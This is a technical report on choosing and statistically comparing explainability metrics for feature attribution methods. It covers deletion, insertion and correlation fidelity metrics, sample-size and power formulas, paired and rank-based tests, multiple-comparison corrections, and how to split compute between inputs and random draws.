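# Choosing explainability metrics for attribution methods: sample size, ranking stability and the use of several metrics

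## What attribution methods are and how metrics score them

An attribution method gives each input feature of a machine learning model a number for its contribution to one output. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. The list of numbers is an attribution, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap when the input is an image. An explainability metric is a rule for scoring an attribution or an attribution method's behaviour. Researchers use these scores to compare methods and choose one for a given model.

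In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) applied their attribution method to a photograph of several sheep. ResNet50, an image-classifying neural network, had predicted that the photograph contained a cow. The heatmap for "cow" was strongest on the one black sheep, which the network had apparently mistaken for a cow, perhaps because its training images contained few black sheep.

The chapter *Shapley Values* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook gives an example of attribution for a table row. A model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, against an average prediction of €310,000. The attributions are +€30,000 for a nearby park, +€10,000 for the floor area of 50 m², €0 for being on the second floor and −€50,000 for a ban on cats. These add up to −€10,000, the difference between this prediction and the average. They describe how the model arrived at its price, and a cat ban may affect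 actual market prices quite differently.

Seven methods come up again and again in comparisons:

- The gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that feature.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input, such as a plain grey image, to the actual input, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two.
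- Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the internal maps in the last convolutional layer of an image network, then combines them into a coarse heatmap.
- LIME removes random subsets of features, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, whose coefficients serve as the attribution.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, as in the apartment example: a feature's value is the average change in the output when the feature joins each possible group of the others.
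- DeepLIFT compares the activation of every neuron with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features.
- Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and records how far the output falls.

### Why attributions need scoring

Two methods often give different attributions for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods using rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order of features to −1 for the reverse order. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations on multiple defendants. For an image classifier, the correlation across pixels between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) was 0.001.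 The correlation between LIME and the KernelSHAP version of SHAP was about 0.90, but they scored large patches of the image instead of single pixels. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. One gave the example of a loan decision for which two methods rank salary and credit score in opposite orders.

Later work explains much of this. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace disagreements to choices inside each method, such as the reference input, the path along which it integrates gradients, or how it perturbs the input. They conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes that changing the settings of a single method can also cause disagreements.

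For a real model, there is usually no known correct attribution to compare a method's output with. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding one would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the attribution was meant to supply. Human judgement is a poor substitute because a correct heatmap can look wrong. For example, if a model recognises cows by the grass around them, a correct heatmap highlights the grass. The paper adds that a person looking at an odd heatmap cannot tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault.

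Researchers can work out the true attribution for some synthetic tasks. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built three such tasks with tabular data and argued that people mostly choose methods for real tables by convention. For real data, most metrics instead change the input and compare the model's response with the attribution.

### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

Fidelity is how well an attribution reflects what the model does. Many papers call it faithfulness or correctness. Some also call it "completeness" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). The best-known fidelity metrics remove features in the order the attribution ranks them and track the model's output. If the top-ranked features matter to the model, the output should fall quickly.

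Removing a feature means replacing it with a masking value, such as the dataset mean, random noise or a blurred version of the surrounding pixels. The removal can run in MoRF order (most relevant first) or LeRF order (least relevant first). Write $f(x)$ for the output under study, usually the score of the predicted class, and $x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}$ or $x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}$ for the input after $k$ removals. In the form used by Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, deletion is the average output over $L$ removals:

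$$\text{Del}_{\text{MoRF}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big), \qquad \text{Del}_{\text{LeRF}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big)$$

Insertion runs the other way. It starts from a fully masked input and restores the original features one by one. With $d$ features in all, restoring the $k$ most relevant leaves the $d-k$ least relevant still masked, so the formulas reuse the same masked inputs:

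$$\text{Ins}_{\text{MoRF}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{(d-k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big), \qquad \text{Ins}_{\text{LeRF}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{(d-k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big)$$

| Metric | Starting point | Features changed first | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, MoRF | original input | most relevant | low |
| Deletion, LeRF | original input | least relevant | high |
| Insertion, MoRF | masked input | most relevant | high |
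| Insertion, LeRF | masked input | least relevant | low |

If insertion and deletion both run through every feature with the same masking value, inserting features in MoRF order produces the same inputs as deleting them in LeRF order, but in reverse. The two averages differ by an endpoint term that is the same for every method, so they rank the methods identically. In practice the set-ups often differ. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced insertion, deleted pixels by setting them to a constant but inserted them into a blurred image, because a shape on a plain background can mislead the classifier, which may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Gevaert and colleagues masked at most 15% of the pixels because heavily masked images no longer resemble the model's training data.

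As a worked example of deletion in MoRF order, take a model that outputs 0.90 on the untouched input. Four removals in the order given by method A bring the output to 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Method B's order gives 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The deletion scores are

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.50+0.30+0.20+0.10}{4} = 0.275, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.80+0.40+0.20+0.10}{4} = 0.375$$

Lower is better, so A scores better on this input. Both orders end at 0.10, and the whole difference comes from the first two removals, because the model relied on the features A ranked first but not on those B ranked first.

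AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, measures the average drop in the output instead of its average level. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, defined it as

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images and the term for $k=0$ is zero. On the single input above, A's drops are 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, for an AOPC of 0.50. B's AOPC is 0.42. Higher is better, so A wins again. This had to happen, because on one input AOPC equals $\frac{L}{L+1}\big(f(x) - \text{Del}_{\text{MoRF}}\big)$ and $f(x)$ is the same for both methods. With the same inputs, masking value and number of steps, AOPC and MoRF deletion always produce the same ranking.

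Samek and colleagues also compared every method with a random ordering of image regions. The random ordering is a reference method, a simple baseline that any useful method should beat. In their 2015 experiments, the gradient method scored below it on one of three datasets.

### Fidelity as a correlation

Deletion, insertion and AOPC depend only on the order of the features. Attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 get the same deletion score as attributions of 100, 3, 2 and 1. The correlation form of fidelity also takes the sizes into account. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined it over subsets $S$ of the features, all of the same size:

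$$\mu_F = \underset{S}{\text{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f\big(x_{[S]}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $x_{[S]}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to the masking value. The score is the correlation, over many subsets, between the sum of a subset's attributions and the drop in output when that subset is masked. A score of 1 means that the drop increases exactly linearly with the summed attributions. Multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change the score, which makes it easier to compare methods whose attributions are on different scales.

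An image has too many subsets to try all of them, so implementations pick some at random. Gevaert and colleagues used 100 per image for a closely related metric, Sensitivity-n, and warned that the approximation gets worse for larger images.

In all of these formulas, $f$ can be either a probability or a logit, the raw score that the network produces before converting it to a probability. The choice can change which methods rank best, according to deel-ai's *API* documentation for Xplique, a software library of attribution methods and metrics.

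### From scores to a ranking

Researchers compare attribution methods by applying each one to every evaluation input (an image, a text or a table row) and computing every metric on the results. This gives one score for each combination of input, method and metric. The table below shows illustrative scores for four inputs and three methods; the deletion scores of A and B on input 1 come from the worked example.

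| Evaluation input | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Deletion, random | Correlation, A | Correlation, B | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0.600 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.410 | 0.350 | 0.520 | 0.40 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.220 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.335 | 0.315 | 0.550 | 0.43 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| Mean | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.530 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

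Averaging each column over the inputs and sorting the means gives one ranking per metric. Deletion ranks A first, then B, then the random attributions, while correlation ranks B above A. Shanklin and colleagues show that fidelity metrics can favor opposite explanations of the same output.

A has the better average deletion score, but B scores better on inputs 2 and 4, which the averages don't show. The paired differences, A's score minus B's on the same input, are −0.100, +0.060, −0.080 and +0.020. Their mean is −0.025, which is much smaller than their spread.

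Published comparisons often report only mean scores. On ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) reported mean deletion scores of 0.1076 for RISE, 0.1217 for LIME, 0.1232 for Grad-CAM and 0.1421 for occlusion. Insertion ranked the methods in the same order. The ±0.0005 margin on the RISE score came from three runs with new random masks, so it does not describe how scores vary from image to image. These figures don't show whether the gap of 0.0015 between LIME and Grad-CAM would hold on other images. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the order of methods under deletion also changes with the masking value.

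### Other families of metrics

Fidelity is one of several properties that metrics measure, and reviews differ in what they call these properties. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. The five families below follow *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), which also lists a sixth, axiomatic metrics.

- Fidelity metrics measure how well an attribution reflects what the model does.
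- Robustness metrics measure how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, for instance by taking the largest change over many small perturbations.
- Complexity metrics measure how widely an attribution spreads over the features. Bhatt and colleagues use entropy, which is zero when a single feature carries the whole attribution.
- Randomisation metrics measure how much an attribution changes after someone scrambles the model's weights or swaps the target class; a method that ignores such changes is not explaining the model.
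- Localisation metrics measure whether an attribution falls inside a region that people have marked, such as a box around the object.

Deletion and similar metrics need only the finished attribution. Robustness and randomisation metrics require running the attribution method again on altered inputs or models, which can be slow if the method needs a lot of compute. According to the *User guidelines* for Quantus, another library of metrics, no single metric is enough to judge a method.

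### "Sample", "stability" and "baseline"

The word "sample" has more than one meaning in this literature. Petsiuk and colleagues set LIME's "number of samples" to 1,000, meaning perturbed copies of one image, while Gevaert and colleagues computed scores on 256 "samples" per dataset, meaning 256 images. In this report, each image is an evaluation input, the 256 images together are a sample set, and each perturbed copy is a random draw. Each random mask, subset or seed inside a metric or method is also a random draw. Extra random draws make the score on one image more precise, but they don't add images to the comparison.

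"Stability" often refers to a single attribution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, uses the word for robustness, meaning how little an attribution changes under perturbation. Ranking stability is how far the order of methods stays the same when another sample set from the same population replaces the first. A highly robust method can still change rank from one sample set to the next.

"Baseline" has at least three meanings. Picard and colleagues use it for the masking value inside a metric. Descriptions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use it for the reference input from which the method measures contributions. Samek and colleagues use it for their random ordering, which is a reference method. A single experiment can involve all three, for instance when it tests Integrated Gradients, with a black reference input, against random attributions and scores both by deletion, with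 blur as the masking value.

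## How many evaluation inputs a comparison needs

The number of evaluation inputs a comparison needs depends on the size of the gap the researcher wants to detect, how much the difference between two methods' scores varies from input to input, and how many pairs of methods the researcher compares.

The four inputs in the previous section's illustrative table are far too few to show which method is better. Method A's mean deletion score was better by 0.025, but the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.077. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap therefore runs from 0.148 in A's favour to 0.098 in B's. With that standard deviation, a researcher would need 75 inputs to detect a gap of 0.025 reliably, according to the formula below.

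### The sample-size formula

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two language models on the same test questions. The formula also applies to comparing two attribution methods on the same inputs, because both comparisons use one paired difference per item.

Let $D_i$ be method A's score minus method B's on input $i$, with the sign reversed for metrics such as deletion, where lower is better, so that a positive $D_i$ always favours A. If the $n$ inputs are a random sample from a large population, their mean difference $\bar{D}$ estimates the true gap with a standard error of $\sigma_D/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With many inputs, $\bar{D}$ is approximately normally distributed around the true gap, even if the individual differences are not.

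A test declares a difference when $\bar{D}$ lies more than $z_{\alpha/2}$ standard errors from zero. Now suppose the true gap is $\delta$. To detect it with probability $1-\beta$, the threshold must lie $z_\beta$ standard errors below $\delta$:

$$z_{\alpha/2}\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}} = \delta - z_\beta\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

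- $\alpha$ is the error rate, the probability of declaring a difference between two equally good methods. For 5%, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96.
- $1-\beta$ is the power, the probability of detecting a true gap of size $\delta$. For 80%, $z_\beta$ is 0.84.
- $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Part of it comes from real variation between inputs and part from random draws inside the metric or method.
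- $\delta$ is the smallest gap worth detecting, in the units of the metric.

With a standard deviation of 0.20, a 5% error rate and 80% power, detecting a gap of 0.05 requires $(2.80 \times 0.20/0.05)^2$, or 126 inputs, and detecting a gap of 0.02 requires 785. Halving the gap quadruples the number of inputs. Raising the power to 90% has a smaller effect, increasing the number for a gap of 0.05 from 126 to 169.

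When the number of inputs is already fixed, the same formula gives the smallest gap that the comparison can reliably detect:

$$\delta = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

All of this assumes independent inputs. Frames from one video, or several scans of one patient, resemble each other, so an extra frame adds less information than a new video would. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Reducing it to 0.44 again would take about nine times as many questions, if the new ones came with new passages.

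### What pairing saves

Some inputs are easy for every method. If a model's output collapses as soon as anything in an image changes, for example, every method gets a good deletion score on that image. Taking the difference on each input removes this shared part. With standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ for the two methods' scores and a correlation of $\rho$ between them,

$$\sigma_D^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

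If each method has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the correlation is 0.68, $\sigma_D$ is 0.20, as in the example above. Scoring both methods on the same 126 inputs requires 252 attributions. If the methods ran on separate groups of inputs, there would be no correlation term, and each group would need about 393 inputs, for a total of 786 attributions. Pairing reduces the total less when the correlation is lower. Two methods that do well on different inputs may have a correlation near zero, and pairing them would then reduce the total by little or nothing.

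In Miller's example, the formula gives 969 questions for a variance of 1/9 and a gap of 0.03, and Miller concludes that new language-model evaluations should contain at least 1,000. The formula is correct, but the variance contains an arithmetic error. Miller assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives a variance of 1/12 and lowers the number to 727 questions. Neither 969 nor 727 is a general rule for attribution metrics, whose scores have their own spread and correlations.

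Pairing also affects how to read error bars, because a paired test can detect a difference between two methods even when their intervals overlap. On the 126 inputs above, each method's mean has a 95% interval of about ±0.044, so the intervals overlap if the means are 0.05 apart. A paired test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.005, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the general point for language models that a single error bar per model cannot, in general, support every comparison, because the noise in a difference depends on which two models are compared.

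### Comparing many methods

Ten methods form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and a researcher tested each pair at the 5% level, two or three pairs would appear to differ by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5%. For 45 tests, each p-value must fall below 0.0011. This raises $z_{\alpha/2}$ from 1.96 to 3.26 and the number of inputs from 126 to about 270. Each additional test adds fewer inputs than the one before, so using five metrics on the same ten methods requires 225 tests but only about 330 inputs. Testing only whether one chosen method beats the other nine requires nine tests and about 210 inputs.

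Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. With three tests and p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0167 for all three, so only the smallest passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. It makes sense to plan $n$ with Bonferroni, which is simpler and slightly cautious, and analyse the results with Holm.

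Fully ranking ten methods can take far more inputs than these figures suggest, because there must be enough to separate the closest pair. In Petsiuk and colleagues' 2018 results, LIME and Grad-CAM differed by 0.0015 on the deletion metric. If their paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.10, separating them would take about 35,000 images. It is often more sensible to report such methods as tied.

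### The Wilcoxon test and the win rate

Gevaert and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing attribution methods, because metric scores depend on the image and may not follow a normal distribution. The test ignores zero differences, ranks the other paired differences by absolute size, then adds up the ranks that favour each method. If the methods are equally good and the differences are symmetric around zero, the two sums should be similar.

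On the four inputs from the earlier table, the differences have sizes 0.020, 0.060, 0.080 and 0.100, with ranks 1 to 4. The ranks favouring A are 3 and 4, which sum to 7, and those favouring B are 1 and 2, which sum to 3. The p-value is 0.63. Even if all four differences had favoured A, the p-value would have been 0.125, so four inputs can never reach the 5% level with this test, which needs at least six.

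For normally distributed differences, the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more inputs than a test on the mean, or about 132 instead of 126. It often needs fewer inputs than the test on the mean when a few extreme differences inflate the standard deviation. A test on the mean can still be valid when scores are not normal because, as Miller notes, the average of enough scores with finite variance is approximately normal.

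The win rate is the fraction of images on which method A scores better than method B, which a p-value does not measure. Gevaert and colleagues reported it as the "common language effect size" and used it to compare DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a slower method that averages DeepLIFT attributions over several reference images. The two had similar scores overall, but on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of images by most metrics. Someone choosing between them can weigh that win rate against the extra computing time.

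The sign test checks whether a win rate differs from 50%. It counts wins and ignores their size, treating each input as a coin toss. To detect a true win rate of $p$, it needs

$$n = \left(\frac{0.5\,z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

Detecting a win rate of 60% takes about 194 inputs, and detecting one of 80% takes only about 20. If the differences are normally distributed, a mean difference of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives a win rate of almost exactly 60%. A test on the mean detects that difference with 126 inputs, about 70 fewer than a test that counts wins and ignores their size.

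### When the mean and the win rate disagree

Suppose A beats B by 0.02 on 80% of inputs and loses by 0.12 on the other 20%. The mean difference is

$$0.8 \times 0.02 - 0.2 \times 0.12 = -0.008$$

so B is better on average, although A has a win rate of 80%.

The Wilcoxon test favours A, with a p-value of about 0.009. With 100 inputs, A's 80 small wins take ranks 1 to 80, which add up to 3,240. B's 20 large wins take ranks 81 to 100, which add up to 1,810. B's wins are six times as large as its losses, but the ranks reflect only that they are larger.

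More inputs make the conflict stronger. With 400 inputs in the same proportions, the Wilcoxon test favours A with a p-value well below 0.001, while a test on the mean favours B with a p-value of 0.004. Both results are correct because the tests concern different quantities.

The researcher therefore has to choose between the mean and the win rate before looking at the scores, because choosing afterwards would allow them to name either method as the winner. The mean suits uses in which a badly wrong attribution does much more harm than a slightly worse one, such as checking a medical model for reliance on irrelevant features. The win rate suits uses in which any improvement on an input counts the same, whatever its size. Reporting the other quantity as well shows when the two favour different methods.

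### Sample sizes in use

The number of inputs varies widely across published comparisons of attribution methods. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) used 50 table rows from each of four datasets. It ran every method 50 times on each row, but these repeated random draws don't add to the number of inputs. Gevaert and colleagues used 64 images for a pilot study and 256 per dataset for their main comparison.

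In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) evaluated uncertainty attributions, which measure how much each feature contributes to a model's uncertainty. They used 500 inputs, 100 from each of five train-test splits. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) scored 200 images for each of three random seeds.

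The largest study here, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026), used about 70,000 images. They measured robustness by altering each image, for example by rotating it or adding noise, and kept only the images for which the model's prediction stayed the same. They report that the smallest of their 240 experimental conditions retained 553 pairs of original and altered images. The true minimum may be lower, because they also report that shifting the image sideways preserved at most 0.6% of predictions, which would leave no more than 240 pairs from the 40,000 images in their largest dataset.

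The table gives the smallest gap detectable at each sample size with 80% power, assuming the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for 45 comparisons.

| Study | Inputs | Gap, one comparison | Gap, 45 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti and colleagues, per dataset | 50 | 0.079 | 0.116 |
| Gevaert and colleagues, pilot | 64 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
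| Gevaert and colleagues, main study | 256 | 0.035 | 0.051 |
| Schiller and colleagues, five splits | 500 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, smallest reported condition | 553 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| Cedro and Chlebus, three seeds | 600 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, all images | 70,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The standard deviation of 0.20 is an assumption, and the true value differs between metrics and pairs of methods. If it were 0.10, every gap in the table would halve. The table also assumes that all inputs are independent, so its gaps may be too small for the studies that pooled several splits or seeds.

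Fifty inputs are enough when one method is far ahead. Conti and colleagues counted how many of the top-ranked features kept a clearly distinguishable order over repeated runs. For a random forest trained on heart disease data, their published proportions imply that SHAP did better than LIME on 32 of the 50 rows and worse on 13, with 5 ties. A sign test on the 45 untied rows gives a p-value of about 0.007.

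By contrast, some of the gaps between methods in Schiller and colleagues are very small. On a wine quality dataset, Integrated Gradients scored 0.891 on a deletion-style metric, and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input scored 0.897. With 500 inputs, a paired test could reliably detect this gap only if the standard deviation of the differences were below about 0.05. The standard deviation could be that low, since the two methods are closely related, but readers cannot work it out from a table of means.

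With a very large sample, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. With 70,000 inputs, even a difference of 0.002 would usually pass the test. Whether a difference that small matters depends on how people will use the attributions.

### Power calculated after the experiment

Cedro and Chlebus included a power analysis in their study of whether larger image models yield better attributions. They compared 11 models on three datasets, using five attribution methods and two localisation metrics. Of 90 tests for an effect of model size, 42 showed a significant difference, and the largest model came first in only 11 of those. Cedro and Chlebus corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This is a weaker guarantee than that of Holm's method, which limits the probability of any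 false positive.

A result of no difference is informative only if the test had enough power to detect one. Cedro and Chlebus estimated power by resampling their observed scores 1,000 times, repeating the test on each resample and counting how often the p-value fell below 0.05. This measures the power to detect the effect observed in their data. They describe the estimates as slightly optimistic and only indicative.

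Statisticians have long objected to this kind of calculation. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call the use of power calculations to interpret a finished experiment "fundamentally flawed", because observed power is the p-value in another form. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains that a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%. If the true effect equals an observed effect that lies right on the significance threshold, half of repeat experiments would fall on each side of that threshold. A larger p-value always means lower observed power, so a non-significant result will always seem underpowered.

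The published figures follow this pattern closely. The table below lists four comparisons between a smaller and a larger Vision Transformer on a chest X-ray dataset. The middle column shows the power calculated from each p-value, using the standard formula for a normally distributed test statistic.

| Published p-value | Power implied by the p-value | Published power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
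| 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The small discrepancies are in the expected direction, because the correction for multiple tests makes the published p-values larger but is not included in the power estimates.

Sources disagree somewhat about how far the objection extends. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) defends some power calculations based on observed effects but agrees that they are often uninformative for a single test. The University of Texas' *Common Misteaks* web page says that a retrospective calculation may help plan a future study, depending on the method, but cannot describe the power of the study it came from.

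Calculating power for an effect size chosen in advance avoids the problem and gives a more favourable view of the study. For comparisons between two models, Cedro and Chlebus measured effects with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random score from one model exceeds a random score from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. With 600 independent scores per model, and before any correction for multiple tests, their test has 80% power to detect a delta of about 0.09, which they class as negligible. A non-significant result between two models is therefore reasonable evidence that any difference is small.

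That conclusion depends on the 600 scores being independent, which is doubtful. The test split of the chest X-ray dataset has only about 437 images, so 600 draws must include repeats if the split stayed the same for all three seeds. If the scores carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, the smallest detectable delta would rise to about 0.16. The tests also treated the models' scores as unrelated groups. If every model was scored on the same images, a paired test could have detected smaller differences.

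### Setting the number with a pilot

A pilot is a small trial run used to estimate the standard deviation of the paired differences, the only term in the formula that can't be chosen. The procedure below applies to comparisons of mean scores.

1. Fix the metric and its settings, the methods, the list of pairs to test, and the smallest gap that would change the choice of method. If the metric's units mean little on their own, the gap between a good method and random attributions gives a sense of scale. A tenth of it might be a reasonable target.

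2. Draw about 64 inputs at random from the population of interest and score every method on all of them. If inputs come in groups, such as scans from the same patient, draw whole groups and calculate the standard error from the groups.

3. Calculate the standard deviation of the paired differences for each pair. An estimate from 64 inputs is still rough: for normally distributed differences, a pilot value of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.24. Planning with 0.24 is safer and raises the 126 inputs to 181.

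4. Put that value into the formula with the gap from step 1 and the error rate divided by the number of tests. Use the largest $n$ that any pair requires. For 45 comparisons at a standard deviation of 0.24, this is about 390.

5. Do not replace the chosen gap with the one seen in the pilot. If the pilot shows a gap of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% interval for the true gap runs from 0.001 to 0.099. The matching sample sizes run from 33 to more than 300,000.

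6. If $n$ is more than the budget allows, calculate the smallest gap that the affordable number can detect. When that gap is too large to be useful, test fewer pairs or drop the comparison.

7. Score all methods on $n$ new inputs. Reusing the pilot inputs would bias the result if the pilot influenced which methods or metrics stayed in the comparison. Do not stop early because a p-value has dropped below 0.05, since repeated checking raises the false-positive rate.

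8. Report $n$, the mean paired difference with its confidence interval, the standard deviation of the differences, the win rate and the Holm-corrected p-value for each pair. The software described in *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for language-model evaluations, automates similar comparisons from a table of per-item scores. Publishing that table with the results lets other researchers plan their own comparisons without a new pilot.

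## Randomness inside the metric and the attribution method

Many metrics and some attribution methods give a different result each time they run on the same input. A fidelity correlation depends on which random subsets of features the metric masks, and LIME's coefficients depend on which perturbed copies of the input it randomly generates. This noise adds to the spread of the paired differences, so a comparison needs more inputs.

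Suppose the score on each input is an average over $k$ random draws. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the between-input variance, meaning the variance of the scores that the inputs would have after infinitely many draws. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the within-input variance, from one draw to the next on the same input. The mean score over $n$ inputs then has variance

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

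Miller derives the same split for language-model tests. Adding inputs shrinks both terms, but taking more draws per input shrinks only the within-input term. The table shows three ways to allocate 10,000 draws when the between-input variance is 0.04 and the within-input variance is 0.16.

| Inputs | Draws per input | Between-input term | Within-input term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.000400 | 0.000016 | 0.020 |
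| 1,000 | 10 | 0.000040 | 0.000016 | 0.0075 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.000004 | 0.000016 | 0.0045 |

The within-input term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of draws.

When comparing two methods, both variances should be those of the paired difference. With the values above, the sample-size formula gives 628 inputs to detect a gap of 0.05 with one draw per input, 176 with ten draws and 131 with 100. More draws cannot reduce the number of inputs below 126. Scoring both methods with the same random masks usually cancels part of the noise in the difference.

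### Dividing a budget between inputs and draws

One draw per input looks best in the table, which leaves out the computation needed to produce the attributions. The last row needs 100 times as many attributions as the first.

Let $c_a$ be the cost of computing the attributions for one input and $c_d$ the cost of one draw. A budget $B$ pays for $n = B/(c_a + k c_d)$ inputs, which gives

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\Big)(c_a + k c_d) = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sigma_b^2 c_a + \sigma_w^2 c_d + \sigma_b^2 c_d\,k + \frac{\sigma_w^2 c_a}{k}\Big)$$

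Only the last two terms depend on $k$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_a}{c_d}}$$

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for coding tests, where a new problem costs much more than another run on an existing one.

If the attributions for one input take as much compute as 100 model runs and each draw takes one run, the best $k$ is 20, given the variances above. The next table assumes a budget of 60,000 model runs.

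| Draws per input | Inputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 594 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 545 | 0.0101 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.0098 |
| 40 | 428 | 0.0101 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 0.027 |

Halving or doubling the best $k$ makes the standard error only 3% larger, so a rough estimate of the variances is enough. Very large values of $k$ waste compute, but they are common for infidelity, a metric from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019). Infidelity perturbs the input at random and averages the squared gap between the actual drop in output and the drop that the attribution predicts. Gevaert and colleagues used 1,000 draws per image, and *TimeREISE* (2022), a study of time-series attributions, used 1,000 for each of its 100 inputs. A thousand draws would be the best choice only if the variance ratio times the compute ratio were a million.

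When the random draws are inside the attribution method, each repeat requires a new attribution. Almost no computation is shared between repeats on the same input, so one run on each of many inputs is best. If no more inputs are available, repeats are the only way to gain precision, and they can reduce the variance by a factor of at most $1 + \sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$. That limit is 5 for the values above. Zhou and colleagues measured a median limit of 1.34 across 14 language models on coding problems, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical confidence interval by 14%.

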